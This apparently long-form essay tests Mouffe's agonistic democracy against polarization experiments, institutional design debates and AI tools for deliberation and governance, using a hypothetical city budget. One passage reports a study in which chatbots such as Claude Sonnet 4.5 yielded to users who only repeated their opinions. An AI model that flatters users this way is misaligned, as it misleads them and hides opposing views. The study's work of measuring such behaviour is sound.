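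The results look different outside the United States. Berntzen and his colleagues surveyed about 18,000 people in nine democracies in the spring of 2022. They told some respondents that, according to research, supporters of their favourite and least-liked parties have quite a lot in common, and asked them to write down at least three similarities. The exercise warmed feelings towards the least-liked party's supporters by 3 to 10 points in six countries, though the American result was too uncertain to be more than suggestive. Across the whole sample, it made people less inclined to avoid opponents or discriminate against them, and more supportive of everyone's right to vote and of the disliked party's right to take part in elections.

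Berntzen told the University of Bergen that this shows "a clear causal relationship" and that too much polarization is dangerous, but his data support a weaker conclusion. In Britain, Poland, Germany and Sweden, the exercise improved at least one attitude towards opponents as people and at least one towards the political system, though not always the same ones. In the United States it did neither. In Italy several attitudes got worse, and people became more opposed to compromise and more tolerant of aggression. Overall, support for aggression didn't fall, and people didn't become more critical of politicians who break the rules. In Brazil support for democratic norms rose slightly even though feelings towards opponents hadn't warmed, which suggests that thinking about similarities can affect people's views on rights without making them like their opponents more.

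The type of question may also explain part of the difference. Broockman and colleagues argue that abstract survey questions exaggerate the role of hostility, because respondents with no details to go on fall back on their feelings. When they described a particular situation in which a party could gain by breaking a norm, feelings made no difference. Berntzen's questions about voting rights were general. A respondent has nothing to lose by endorsing the other party's right to stand for election in a survey, so her answer is limited evidence of what she would do in a close race.

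These experiments don't show that years of hostility are harmless, because they changed feelings only briefly. When the megastudy team questioned some participants again about two weeks later, its effects on animosity had shrunk to 32% of their original size, and its effects on support for undemocratic practices to 7%. Someone who has despised the other party for twenty years may have formed views about its rights that a fifteen-minute experiment can't undo. Broockman and colleagues also acknowledge that they mainly succeeded in reducing hostility, so increasing it might have effects they couldn't detect.

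### Disliking opponents and denying their rights

Agonists should welcome the finding that dislike and anti-democratic attitudes don't simply move together, because Mouffe's distinction between adversaries and enemies depends on their being separable. A homeowner might find the tenants' committee insufferable and rate its members at 5 on a 100-point feeling thermometer, but be outraged if anyone stopped them from standing for the council. By Mouffe's definition, he treats them as adversaries. His neighbour might like the tenants and rate them at 80, but think that people who rent are too short-sighted to vote on long-term debts. Their ratings alone would make her seem the better democrat, even though she denies her opponents' right to compete.

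Like the homeowner, many Americans who dislike the other party still seem to reject cheating it. The megastudy's untreated participants averaged 68.1 out of 100 on animosity, compared with 26.5 on support for undemocratic practices and 10.8 on support for partisan violence. These scales measure different things, so the scores aren't directly comparable.

Some treatments that Voelkel and colleagues tested reduced partisan animosity but increased support for undemocratic practices. One told participants that the news media profit from division and that most Democrats and Republicans belong to an "exhausted majority" that is tired of it. This lowered animosity by about 10 points, more than almost any other treatment. Asking people to describe a likable supporter of the other party also had both effects. An agonist might suspect that people who are tired of conflict lose patience with the procedures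 that keep it going. That would fit the first treatment better than the second, and Voelkel and colleagues found that the increases in support for undemocratic practices came from different political groups under different treatments, so a single explanation is unlikely.

The treatments that most strengthened democratic norms are more relevant to how adversaries might stay adversaries. In the most effective one, participants estimated how many of the other party's supporters favour undemocratic actions, then learned the true figure, which was much lower than most had guessed. Participants' own support for such actions fell by 5.8 points. People seem more willing to keep to the rules when they learn that their opponents do.

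Another treatment illustrates agonism well, because it made people somewhat more willing to live under the same rules as their opponents while hardly making them like those opponents more. It was a 2020 campaign film in which the Democratic and Republican candidates for governor of Utah appeared together and, while still competing, promised to accept the result and a peaceful transfer of power. Watching it reduced support for undemocratic practices by 2.2 points and support for violence by 2 points, which put it among the four most effective treatments on each measure. It was among the five least effective at reducing animosity.

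These effects are small, and the effects on norms mostly faded. They still help fill the gap that Erman found in Mouffe's account, which doesn't explain how enemies come to share a commitment to liberty and equality. In the United States, at least, opponents already share part of that commitment but don't know that the other side does. Mouffe treats the conflictual consensus as something that adversaries have, but whether each side believes that the other has it may matter as much. A council that wanted to calm the tenants and homeowners could get both sides to say publicly that they will accept the vote, without asking either to like the other or to give way on the budget.

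*High prevalence of antagonizing rhetoric in trending topics on Twitter/X* (Pournaki and Olbrich, 2026) examines how people address their opponents, which surveys can't show, using more than 17 million German tweets from April 2021 to July 2023. It distinguishes antagonization, which portrays someone as an enemy or threat or attacks them with contempt, from criticism, which objects to what someone does or thinks while treating them as a legitimate participant. A language model sorted the tweets, and the researchers corrected its totals using 1,000 tweets they had labelled themselves. In trending topics, 32.7% of tweets were antagonizing and 21.1% were critical, compared with 18.2% and 12.0% in a random sample of German tweets from four of those months.

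Their distinction comes from the same part of political theory as Mouffe's, but they say it isn't hers. Mouffe allows adversaries to be passionate and rude as long as they accept each other's right to take part. A tweet that calls a minister an idiot and hopes she loses the next election would count as antagonizing under their rules, even though its author accepts the election. So a third of tweets is probably too high an estimate of antagonism in Mouffe's sense.

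The classification also doesn't show when hostility is justified. Left-leaning users antagonized the AfD, a right-wing populist party, more than any other party, yet it wasn't among the 20 targets they criticized most. Right-leaning users most often antagonized the Greens. Someone who sincerely believes that the AfD threatens democracy, and says so, has portrayed it as a threat. Whether she has wronged an adversary or correctly identified an enemy depends on what the AfD would do with power, which can't be determined by counting tweets. Mouffe has trouble drawing the same boundary between adversaries and enemies.

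Sharing patterns are more encouraging. Users retweeted critical tweets 2.2 times as often as tweets that opposed nobody, and antagonizing tweets 1.6 times as often. The most active retweeters on each side seldom shared anything from the other side's leading accounts. When they did, they favoured critical tweets, and shared antagonizing tweets little or no more than neutral ones. Pournaki and Olbrich infer that antagonizing language mainly serves to hold a camp together. That fits the second step of the escalation loop, in which groups turn on doubters and become more committed, and it suggests that insults do little to persuade their targets.

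### Whether contest makes people hostile

There is some evidence that contest itself produces hostility, which the charge against agonism requires. The ten-country experiment on policy disputes is one example, and elections seem to have a similar effect. Hernández, Anduiza and Rico (2021), in *Affective polarization and the salience of elections*, compared surveys from many countries and found that people were less hostile the more time had passed since an election. In the city, that would mean hostility rises every autumn and falls by spring.

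Other results suggest the opposite. Berntzen's team asked a third group to write about how the two parties' supporters differ, expecting this to increase hostility. It didn't, and in several countries feelings towards the other side became slightly warmer. The team suggests that thinking concretely about opponents makes them seem more human, even when the subject is how they differ. In the megastudy, the treatment that reduced animosity most was a video of pairs of British people who got on well despite disagreeing about politics. Many people had feared a surge in hostility after the American presidential election of 2024, but according to the *Election 2024 Report*, the clear result "did not inflame tensions". Republicans still rated Democrats at only 30.3 on the thermometer afterwards.

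Critics of agonism can build a strong case from the first group of findings. For decades the United States has had the sharply different parties and passionate political identities that Mouffe asks for, and between 1978 and 2016 animosity between its partisans rose by about 22 points. If disputes and elections raise hostility, and hostility makes voters more willing to excuse their own side's abuses, then agonists are recommending a cause of the problem they want to solve.

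Agonists read the same history differently. They never claimed that every conflict between parties is healthy. American partisans fight over who the real Americans are, and many believe the other side would abolish democracy if it could. On this reading, hostility arises when opponents stop treating each other as legitimate adversaries, and agonism is meant to prevent that. The Utah film and the corrected misperceptions give this reading some support, since both improved attitudes to democratic rules without asking anyone to stop competing.

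But if agonists say that any contest that turns hostile is no longer agonistic, no amount of hostility could count against agonism. To avoid this, they would have to say in advance which contests they approve of. They could predict that where rival leaders publicly accept each other's right to win, their supporters will do the same, however far apart the parties are on taxes or immigration. The evidence from Utah is a small first test of that prediction. A full test would require following real campaigns for years and asking people what rights their opponents should have, as well as how they feel about them.

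The evidence is less favorable to Mouffe's own preference for clear opposition over coalition. *Who Dislikes Whom?* (Gidron, Adams and Horne, 2023) found that supporters of parties that have governed together tend to dislike each other less. Her critics would expect this, because cooperation gives former rivals something in common. However, Arzheimer and Carter found that votes for the extreme right were more likely after grand coalitions. Both findings could be true, since a coalition might reconcile the supporters of its member parties and also convince some people outside it that they have no one left to vote for. Hostility would then fall in the political center and rise at the extremes, and an average thermometer score wouldn't show the difference.

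The evidence counts more against Mouffe's call for passionate political identities than against her distinction between adversaries and enemies. As she says, people can dislike their opponents and still accept their right to compete. But passionate political identities also do harm that she hardly discusses. Part of that harm occurs in elections, where people who accept their opponents' rights may still vote for a candidate who doesn't.

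None of this shows that a government should take contested decisions away from voters to protect them from one another. In one megastudy treatment, participants were told that their own party dominated American politics and would go on doing so, which gave them less reason to fear losing. Animosity didn't fall, and support for undemocratic practices rose. AI rule would remove that fear in a different way, by making elections matter less, so the comparison is loose. Still, the result gives a defender of AI rule no reason to assume that lower electoral stakes would make people more tolerant.

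AI can also reduce hostility while leaving every decision with voters. *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (Piccardi and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with about 1,250 American users of X during the 2024 presidential campaign. For ten days, a browser extension used a language model to find posts that expressed partisan animosity or anti-democratic attitudes, and moved them down some people's feeds and up others'. People who saw fewer of these posts became about two points warmer towards the other party, and people who saw more became about two points colder. These effects are modest, but the experiment both raised and lowered hostility, which most others failed to do. It also left ordinary political argument in the feed. This favours the agonist reading, because hostility changed with the tone of the political contest while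 the contest continued.

Using such a filter on everyone would raise problems of judgment and consent. Pournaki and Olbrich both know German politics well, yet when they labelled their 1,000 tweets separately, they disagreed about 256 of them. A platform that pushed down antagonizing posts would have to decide many such cases every second, and some users would have their criticism of a minister hidden because a model classified it as contempt. The volunteers in Piccardi's experiment had agreed to take part. If a platform pushed down the tenants' posts during a budget campaign without their agreement, they could reasonably ask who had decided that their anger was unacceptable.

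## Whether agonists can say which institutions they want

The rival candidates in the Utah film could promise to accept the result because the state was about to hold an election. To stay adversaries, rivals need institutions such as a date for the next vote, rules about who may stand, and a court that hears complaints. Agonists depend on such institutions but seldom say which ones they want, and critics call this the institutional deficit.

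Lowndes and Paxton (2018), in *Can agonism be institutionalised?*, collect complaints to this effect, some of them from people who work on agonism themselves. Andreas Kalyvas, for example, says that agonists subordinate "the intricacies of institutional design to philosophical speculation". Wallaschek (2017), in *Chantal Mouffe und die Institutionenfrage*, adds that Mouffe expects institutions to turn antagonism into agonism without making clear what an institution is. The critics don't define the word either, as Malte Miram observes in one of two German essay collections discussed in a review by Kautz (2022), in *Defizit oder Desiderat?*

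Some critics say only that agonists haven't specified which institutions they want. Others say that they can't, because every institution settles something and agonists object to settlements. The agonist case against AI rule could survive the first objection, since agonists can specify their institutions later. The second is far more serious, because if no institution can keep contest open, AI rule's failure to do so doesn't distinguish it from the alternatives.

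### Does every institution close contest?

Lowndes and Paxton attribute agonists' silence about which institutions they want to a paradox. Agonists want every social order to stay open to change, but institutions exist largely to make some things predictable. For example, if a city's rules require the council to vote on the budget on the first Monday in December, anyone who wants to keep arguing until January before the vote loses the chance to do so.

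But agonists need only demand that each rule be open to challenge at some time, and premise 3 requires no more than that. If every rule were open to challenge at once, contest would be impossible, because nobody can fight over a budget while also fighting over who may vote and how to count the votes. The council can instead debate the budget under this year's voting rule and debate the voting rule in the spring.

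Agonists will also want to protect a few rules from the current majority, such as the guarantee of another election. According to Kautz, the editors of both collections conclude that politics stays open only if institutions contain it. So agonists have to say which limits on political contest they prefer, but preferring some to others doesn't make them inconsistent.

Rancière has more difficulty because he defines politics as an interruption of the ordinary order, which he calls the police. Every institution, however generous, therefore belongs to the police. In *Agonism Reloaded*, Tambakaki (2016) describes the result as a democracy that comes alive during a popular struggle, then retreats into institutions and administration. If residents with no registered address, whom the budget survey never reaches, occupied the council chamber and held their own budget debate, Rancière would call that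 politics. If the council then gave them a permanent seat, the seat would be part of the police, and the new arrangement would leave out someone else.

The old council and the AI system are both police on these definitions, so the definitions give no reason to prefer either. But Rancière allows in *Disagreement* that some police orders are better than others, and that the better ones are those that egalitarian interruptions have most often jolted out of their routines. In *Hatred of Democracy* (2005) he lists minimum conditions for calling a representative system democratic. They include short, non-renewable terms of office and a rule that only the people's representatives draw up laws, which is hard to reconcile with AI rule. Kautz reports that Milos Rodatos and Rieke Trimçev also found material for institutional proposals in Rancière and Laclau, whom they picked because hardly anyone expected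 to find it there. Rancière can therefore recommend institutions, though he can't call any of them politics. That limitation seems less serious than his critics suggest.

Some radical democrats don't think theorists should propose institutions at all. Oliver Flügel-Martinsen and Franziska Martinsen, whose essay Kautz also discusses, think theorists should only show that existing institutions could be quite different. Theorists who design and justify institutions would, they think, overestimate their authority over people who practise politics. They have a point, since an agonist who gave the city a finished constitution would be acting much like the designers of the welfare measure. Viader Guerrero (2024) takes a similar view of technology in *Beyond the Digital Public Sphere*, rejecting the assumption that designers can encode democracy as a set of procedures and using Rancière's idea of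 disagreement as an attitude for them to adopt.

This modesty about institutional design is less useful to a councillor who has to vote on a proposal. But if critique is meant to keep institutions open, critics must be able to tell a more open institution from a less open one, which already gives them a standard for design.

### Attempts to fill the gap

In *Institutionalizing Agonistic Democracy* (2011), Wingenbach draws on John Rawls, whom agonists usually treat as an opponent. He argues that a modified version of Rawls's political liberalism describes the institutions most likely to sustain agonistic politics. His version drops Rawls's hope of consensus and any claim that the institutions rest on deep truths about people or morality. It treats them as a framework that history happens to have produced, which people can use for their contests and revise. Lowndes and Paxton object that this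 falls back on Rawls and leaves too little room for contest. If Wingenbach is right, though, agonists could live under something close to the constitutions that many countries already have.

In *Applying Principles of Agonistic Politics to Institutional Design*, Manon Westphal argues that Mouffe, Connolly and Tully supply principles that set requirements for institutions without prescribing a particular design, so a parliament and a village meeting could both meet the same requirement. On this approach, the useful question about an existing institution is how to make it more agonistic.

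Westphal's main test case is the citizens' assembly, a body of randomly chosen residents who hear evidence, discuss it and make recommendations. In *Assessing the Agonistic Potentials of Citizens' Assemblies*, she criticizes the random selection, the narrow focus on information and fair argument, and governments' freedom to pick the recommendations they like. Her book on the subject, reviewed by Möllhoff (2020) in *Die Normativität agonaler Politik*, proposes choosing members because they stand on different sides of a conflict. The aim would be to change how they treat one another more than what they think. Groups that usually have little influence might get a veto. Westphal also wants courts to be able to strike down laws but leave politicians to write the replacements.

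Choosing members by conflict would help the forty residents who object to a road across their ancestors' burial ground. If the city has 10,000 people and draws fifty of them at random, there is only about an 18% chance that any of the forty will be chosen. Westphal's method would give them seats. However, someone has to decide which conflicts should be represented, and people in a conflict that nobody in authority has noticed won't get seats.

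Vetoes are harder to defend on agonist grounds. A veto over closing the youth club would protect the tenants, but vetoes generally favour whoever benefits from things as they are. If the homeowners won a veto over new spending, the tenants could win every argument for new spending and still get none. Möllhoff also points out, as Westphal herself acknowledges, that agonists don't explain why powerful groups would agree to renegotiate their position.

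Lowndes and Paxton turn the question round and ask how to make the design of institutions agonistic. They draw on research showing that institutions are less fixed than they look, because people constantly bend the rules, reinterpret them and work in the gaps between them. They want a design process with five features:

- It is processual, meaning that the argument over the design matters as much as the design.
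- It is collective, so that many kinds of people take part and question old rules as well as proposing new ones.
- It is contextual and builds on local circumstances instead of importing "best practice".
- It is contestable, which means that people can challenge the new arrangements too, for instance through short election cycles and frequent rotation of leaders.
- It is provisional and never arrives at a final form.

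Lowndes and Paxton give the example of participatory budgeting in Porto Alegre, Brazil, where residents ranked spending priorities and had a say in the rules for doing so. They see it as a strength that the city never wrote the process into municipal law, which left people free to restructure or abandon it. Opponents of the process had the same freedom, and the city government suspended it in 2017. Poor residents who had gained from it might have preferred a more permanent arrangement. Keeping institutions contestable and provisional protects those strong enough to contest them, rather than the weak.

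The form of an institution also does not guarantee agonism. Lowndes and Paxton suggest that referendums could suit Mouffe's approach because a yes-or-no question makes people take sides. But they concede that the 2016 Brexit referendum lacked good information and any place for respectful argument, and left a legacy of antagonism.

Marie Paxton is unusual among agonists in having used an experiment. Her doctoral thesis, *Agonistic democracy and the challenges of diversity* (2015), compared three approaches. David Owen's treats contest as a way for citizens to improve their judgment and character, Mouffe's sets adversaries against each other, and Connolly and Tully's aims at inclusion. Paxton concluded that Owen's approach encouraged unity, Mouffe's revived passions, and Connolly and Tully's improved dealings between people in conflict. She proposed an "agonistic day" that would combine them.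 It is encouraging that each approach achieved what its proponents wanted, but one would expect this of exercises built around those aims. Her conclusions also rest partly on her reading of the theorists, and a single day of this kind can't show how people behave after losing something they need. Her later book, *Agonistic Democracy*, explores how institutions might use these ideas and again draws on experimental research, using formats that deliberative democrats developed.

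### How different is this from liberal democracy?

Judging by these proposals, the institutions agonists want are not very different from those liberal democracies already have. Möllhoff doubts Westphal's claim that established democracies have no institution built around conflict, because parliaments seat a government opposite an opposition and the two negotiate. Liberal democracies also hold regular elections, publish judges' dissents and pass laws with expiry dates. The proposed vetoes have precedents too, such as the rule in Northern Ireland's assembly that lets a large enough minority demand that a measure win support from both communities.

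Tambakaki asks why agonism isn't "an edgy version of liberalism". She answers that agonists put more weight on the possibility of an alternative and on the differences that the dominant order silences. That is a fair description, but it distinguishes agonists from liberals mostly by their attitude, not by the institutions they want. Agonists seem to want liberal democracy with strong opposition rights, plus a habit of asking whether the opposition has anything different to offer.

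This is awkward for agonists who present their view as a rival to liberal democracy, but it barely weakens the objection to AI rule. When the council handed over its budget, it gave up control by an elected body with an opposition. A critic of that decision doesn't have to propose a new institution, because the old council may meet premise 3 better than the AI system does.

### Designs for AI that borrow from agonism

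Since Crawford proposed agonism as an ideal for platforms, others have tried to build something like it into AI. In 2019 the legal scholar Mireille Hildebrandt called for "agonistic machine learning". Developers decide what to measure, which data will represent it and which errors matter, and different decisions would produce different profiles of the same person. One model might record the night-shift cleaner by the river as a resident with low civic engagement, while another, trained on the housing office's files, might record six years of unanswered complaints about damp. Hildebrandt wants the people affected to take part in these decisions and to understand how the machines learn. She is mainly concerned with privacy, and argues that no single profile should define a person because no computation captures everything about them.

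Kars Alfrink and his colleagues in Delft have developed "contestable AI", meaning systems that stay open and responsive to dispute from design through to use. Murray-Rust, Alfrink and Zaga (2025) explain in *Towards Meaningful Transparency in Civic AI Systems* that the idea draws on Mouffe. Its guiding image is an "Agonistic Arena", in which designers treat conflict as productive. They create new channels between the people affected and the people in charge, monitor the system continuously on the assumption that it will err, and make its arrangements easy to change and reverse. People can demand a justification as well as an explanation. If a riverside mother asked why the club closed, somebody would have to explain how the score was produced and defend using it.

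She could do this without understanding the model, which is a considerable advantage. But a right to a justification doesn't give anyone else a chance to run the budget. If the operator listens, replies and keeps the welfare measure, contestable AI has worked as a complaints procedure but hasn't met premise 3. Public involvement at the design stage helps with this only if residents can also reject the system.

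Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and Jirotka (2026), in *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair*, argue that AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend, should make disagreement visible. They draw on Berlin and Rawls and cite no agonists, but they share the agonists' suspicion of easy agreement. Training on people's ratings tends to make chatbots agree with their users. A chatbot that agrees with each user seems to represent many views, but it never shows any of them a view they don't already hold.

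They tested this with 198 short conversations in which a user stated a contestable opinion and then insisted on it without giving new reasons. Human coders judged whether the model's second reply marked its own perspective as partial (0 or 1), whether it named the opposing view or evidence (0 or 1), and whether it either held its position with reasons or changed it for a reason (from 0 to 1). The score is the product of the three, so a zero on any of them makes the whole score zero. Claude Sonnet 4.5 moved towards the user in 73% of conversations and averaged 0.21. GPT-4o, tested on 100 of the conversations, averaged 0.14. Both models are now well behind the best, and in a third of the prompts the user was broadly right, so giving way wasn't always a mistake. The differences between topics matter more here, because Claude gave way most readily in disputes about values, which are the ones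 agonists care about. It scored highest on disputes with checkable facts (0.34) and lowest on personal relationships (0.14).

A budget system that named the views it had overridden would weaken premise 4, since it would no longer present its budget as simply correct. It would not weaken premise 3, because the system would still have the power to decide. *AI Pluralism and the Worlds It Misses* (2026) comes closer to what agonists want, arguing that pluralism is stronger when affected communities help define the criteria and when institutions allow revision. It uses the term "ontological flattening" for AI's failure when it imposes one way of seeing the world on all the others. An example would be recording a duty to the dead as the strong feelings of forty residents.

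A different argument for preserving disagreement is that it produces better AI. Fazelpour and Fleisher (2025), in *The Value of Disagreement in AI Design, Evaluation, and Alignment*, point out that developers often use majority votes to settle disagreements between the people who label training data, which can discard the judgments of those who know most about, say, hate speech. This argument may persuade engineers who wouldn't be persuaded by Mouffe. But it justifies keeping disagreement only while disagreement improves the system, whereas premise 3 would still apply if the system had nothing left to learn.

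### Rival budgets for the city

These ideas can be combined in a procedure for the city. Imagine that the council repeals the law that put the AI system in charge and passes this one:

1. In September the city publishes its accounts and a set of forecasts. Each party, and any group with 200 signatures, may have an AI system draft a budget. The sponsor must first state whose gains the budget counts, how heavily, and over how many years.
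2. In October the sponsors publish their budgets, each with a list of objections drafted by a rival's system. Any resident can add an objection in her own words, and the sponsor has to answer it in public.
3. In November residents vote, ranking the budgets if there are more than two.
4. Over the following year, a tenth of residents can force a new vote on any item. For the first six months the city may not do anything irreversible, such as selling the clubhouse.
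5. The budget lapses after a year. The law lapses after four unless a newly elected council renews it, and councillors then go back to writing the budget themselves.

People choose between the drafts and can throw out the whole procedure, so this isn't AI rule. It also differs from AI mediation, which is meant to find a draft most people can accept.

The procedure exposes a choice that the original system hid. Suppose the city has 4,000 tenants, 4,500 homeowners and 1,500 shopkeepers. The tenants' party has a budget that keeps the club and is forecast to give each tenant 6 points of benefit and everyone else 1. The homeowners' party has a budget that resurfaces the roads and is forecast to give each homeowner 6, each shopkeeper 2 and each tenant 1. If all benefits count equally, the roads budget wins by 34,000 points to 30,000. If benefits to tenants count double because tenants are poorer,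 the club budget wins by 54,000 to 38,000. The club budget wins whenever a benefit to a tenant counts for more than 1.2 times a benefit to anyone else, and forecasts can't establish whether it should. Under this procedure each party has to name a weight and defend it to people who prefer another, whereas under AI rule the weight would be built into the system.

So the procedure avoids the objection in premise 4, at least in principle. In practice, people could stop questioning the forecasts, even though somebody had to decide how many points a shorter drive is worth. Sponsors would need the right to challenge them. The parties might also all use the same model and end up with much the same budget. Mouffe compared Jacques Chirac and Lionel Jospin, the main rivals in French politics around 2002, to Coca-Cola and Pepsi, and the comparison could also fit budgets produced with the same model.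 A rival's system writes the objections to each party's plan because a system that flatters its users would call their plan excellent.

Premise 3 requires that the losers have a real chance of winning later. In this city they do, because neither tenants nor homeowners have a majority and either could win with the shopkeepers' support. The tenants might offer the shopkeepers a small tax cut. Mouffe would see such a deal as a respite at best, but Westphal, in *Agonistic Compromise*, argues that agonists have good reason to allow for compromise. In a city with 6,000 homeowners, the tenants might lose every November for twenty years, and the right to try again would be worth very little. That defect, which the old council would have shared, is the best argument for some version of Westphal's vetoes. The descendants will probably lose in either city, but they get a public answer to the objection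 they made and a six-month halt to digging.

Lefort requires that no one own the place of power. An annual vote partly meets this requirement, provided the winners don't describe their 5,500 votes as the will of the city. The expiry date does more to meet it, because a deadlocked council now ends the arrangement. Under the old law, repeal needed a majority, so a deadlock left the AI system in charge. But a supplier can come to own the place of power without any legal title to it. If nobody at city hall can draft a budget by hand after four years, the councillors will renew the law whatever they think of it. The city would have to keep its treasurer's staff practised at drafting budgets and make sure that the parties could change suppliers.

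The design also has ordinary drawbacks. A yearly contest between party budgets may well make the tenants and homeowners dislike each other more, even if their leaders copy the Utah candidates and promise to accept the result.

### Must a critic offer an alternative?

Defenders of AI rule can fairly ask critics what they would put in its place. Whether a critic has to answer depends on what she is claiming. She can show that the budget system wrongs the tenants without proposing anything, just as an engineer can show that a bridge is unsafe without designing another. If she claims that the council should switch the system off, she has to compare the system with an alternative, because the city will still need a budget in January. Flügel-Martinsen and Martinsen can decline to design institutions as long as they make only the first kind of claim.

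Even that claim assumes that something better is possible. It is possible, because different rules can be open to challenge at different times. To answer the charge that agonists don't say which institutions they want, a critic need only point to one workable arrangement that leaves more room for contest than AI rule does. The arrangement doesn't have to be new, perfect or invented by agonists.

Agonists would do better to place the heavier burden of proof on whoever proposes something hard to undo, since other people will have fewer means of correcting any mistake. That rule counts against permanent vetoes as well as permanent AI rule, while a two-year trial that ends by itself would need much less justification. Agonists can't place the burden on whoever wants to change things, because that would protect every existing order, including the ones they attack.

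Agonists sometimes need to do more than point to the old institution. A critic who would rather have Albania's officials than the AI avatar award public contracts owes Albanians an explanation of how to stop the bribes. She might propose that AI flag suspicious bids, a named official decide, and the opposition inspect the files. Even without such a proposal, she may be right that the losing bidders and the voters have lost something they were owed, but Albanians could reasonably decide to accept that loss for a few years.

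## How AI systems reduce disagreement, and what the experiments found

The procedure with rival budgets keeps the city's sides apart until residents vote. Many developers of political AI would rather bring people closer together first, and they have some evidence that they can. If they are right, critics of agonism can argue that people might, with proper help, give up much of the conflict that agonists want to protect.

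Researchers have tried using AI to draft statements that a divided group will accept, to find agreement in people's opinions that nobody had noticed, and to argue with people one at a time until they change their minds. These methods reduce disagreement in different senses, because people can accept the same statement without changing what they want.

### Drafting a statement for the group

Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine, named after the philosopher, uses the first method. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) tested it with 5,734 people in the United Kingdom, who preferred its statements to those of human mediators. Several later systems build on its design.

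It works like a mediator who meets each party alone and then makes a proposal. Participants usually discuss a question in groups of five, but they never speak to one another. A round lasts about 15 minutes:

1. Each person spends five minutes writing a private opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
2. A language model reads all the opinions and drafts 16 candidate statements for the group.
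3. A second, smaller model predicts how each person would rank the 16, going by what that person wrote.
4. The system combines the predicted rankings with a voting rule called the Schulze method and keeps the winner. It repeats steps 2 to 4 until it has several statements to show the group.
5. The participants rank these statements themselves, and the same voting rule picks a winner.
6. Each person writes a private critique of the winner.
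7. The system uses the critiques to draft revised statements. The participants rank those too, and then choose between the first winner and the revised one.

Suppose two tenants, two homeowners and a shopkeeper use the system to discuss the youth club, and it drafts only three statements. Statement A keeps the club open five nights a week and postpones the roads. Statement B resurfaces all the hill roads and closes the club. Statement C keeps the club open three nights a week and resurfaces the worst stretches of road. The second model predicts these rankings:

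| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two tenants | A | C | B |
| Two homeowners | B | C | A |
| Shopkeeper | C | B | A |

C wins despite having the fewest first choices. The homeowners and the shopkeeper prefer it to A, and the tenants and the shopkeeper prefer it to B, so it beats both by three to two. The Schulze method always selects a statement that beats every other in pairwise comparisons. It therefore favours statements that most people find acceptable.

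In the critique round, a tenant objects that her children would have nowhere to go on the other two nights, and a homeowner asks who decides which stretches of road are worst. The system might then draft a version in which the school gym opens on those two nights and the city's engineer ranks the stretches. If all five prefer this version to C, it becomes their joint statement, though none of them wrote it.

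To compare the system with people, Tessler and colleagues formed 75 groups of six and picked one member of each at random to be the mediator. They trained the mediators and promised them a generous bonus for statements the group liked best. Group members preferred the system's statement 56% of the time and the mediator's 44%. The mediators were amateurs, and this comparison had no critique round, so it doesn't show that the system would beat a professional who could revise her draft. But the critique round seems to help. About two thirds of participants preferred the revised statement to the first one, and in a further experiment, revised statements did better when the system was given the critiques than when it wasn't.

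The researchers also asked whether groups became less divided. They subtracted the minority's share of the group from the majority's, so a group that splits three to two scores 60 − 40 = 20, and one that splits four to one scores 80 − 20 = 60. After using the system, groups scored about eight points higher on average, equivalent to one person joining the majority in one of every five groups. In one set of experiments, the share of groups that were unanimous rose from 23% to 39%. Participants said they had moved closer to the group's opinion in 30% of rounds and hadn't moved in 60%.

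In a control experiment, 372 people read and rated one another's opinions without any group statement, and their groups did not become less divided. This suggests that the statement matters. However, these people couldn't reply to one another, so nobody has compared the system with an actual argument. Groups also converged after rounds in which a human mediator's statement beat the machine's. The procedure may therefore cause most of the convergence, in which case AI's main contribution is to make the procedure quick and cheap.

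People moved towards the majority more often than towards the minority. To check whether the system neglected minorities, the researchers used software that places a text on a line between "agree" and "disagree". Minorities made up 29% of their groups on average, and their opinions had a weight of 29% in the first statements and 36% in the revised ones. This suggests that the statements didn't underweight minorities' positions, but the software couldn't measure whether they kept minorities' reasons. It would count the descendants who object to a road across their ancestors' burial ground simply as people who disagree with the road. A statement could lean well towards them by proposing a detour to save some trees, without mentioning the burial ground.

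Tessler and colleagues then ran a virtual citizens' assembly with 200 people chosen to reflect the British population. Separate groups discussed the same nine questions, and on five of them the groups tended to move in the same direction. Support for reducing the number of people in prison rose from 60% to 75%, and for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country from 39% to 51%. Views on Brexit didn't move. The researchers think the common shifts show that deliberation helped shared views emerge, but a model that leaned one way could produce the same pattern. They checked whether groups that saw more statements leaning towards a position moved towards it, and the estimate pointed that way but was too imprecise to distinguish from zero. A lean too slight to matter much in one group of five would matter if every council in the country used the same system.

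Some evidence already suggests that AI can make opinions look more alike than they are. *HABERMOLT* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) describes a public platform on which each user has an AI agent that learns her views and joins discussions in her absence. Opinions that the agents wrote from memory were more similar to one another (0.745, where 1 is the maximum) than opinions they wrote after interviewing their users on the topic (0.649). In one discussion, 36 of 54 opinions began with the same phrase. Only 33 opinions came from topic interviews, so the size of the gap is uncertain. Still, some of the agreement on the platform probably came from the models rather than the users.

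### Finding agreement that already exists

Polis, an online consultation tool, can find common ground without changing anyone's mind. *Bridging Voting and Deliberation with Algorithms* (2025) describes its use in vTaiwan, a Taiwanese consultation process. Participants submit short statements and respond to other people's by voting "agree", "disagree" or "pass". Polis then groups people who voted alike and reports which statements divide the groups and which win support across them. In a vTaiwan consultation on regulating AI, Polis identified five groups.

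Counting support across groups can give a different result from counting heads. *Democratic Policy Development using Collective Dialogues and AI* (2023) sets out a related method that scores each statement by its support in the group that likes it least. If a₁ is the share of the first group that agrees, a₂ the share of the second, and so on, the score is

b = min(a₁, a₂, …, aₙ).

Suppose the city has 4,000 tenants, 4,500 homeowners and 1,500 shopkeepers, and 60% of each group want the school gym to open in the evenings. Only 20% of tenants want to resurface the hill roads first, but 95% of homeowners and 90% of shopkeepers do. The roads have more support overall, at 64% to 60%, but the gym wins on the cross-group score, 60 to 20.

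This could be very useful to a city where tenants and homeowners have fought for months without noticing that they agree about the gym. It resembles the experiment in which researchers told Americans how few of their opponents favour undemocratic actions, because in both cases people learn something true about the other side.

However, the result depends on which groups the software finds. Forty descendants in a city of 10,000 are unlikely to form a separate group, so a statement could score well even if all forty rejected it. Statements can also win wide support because they hardly matter. "The city should spend money wisely" would probably do better than any statement about the club. *Probably Approximately Consensus* (2026) argues that a meaningful consensus has to concern issues people find important.

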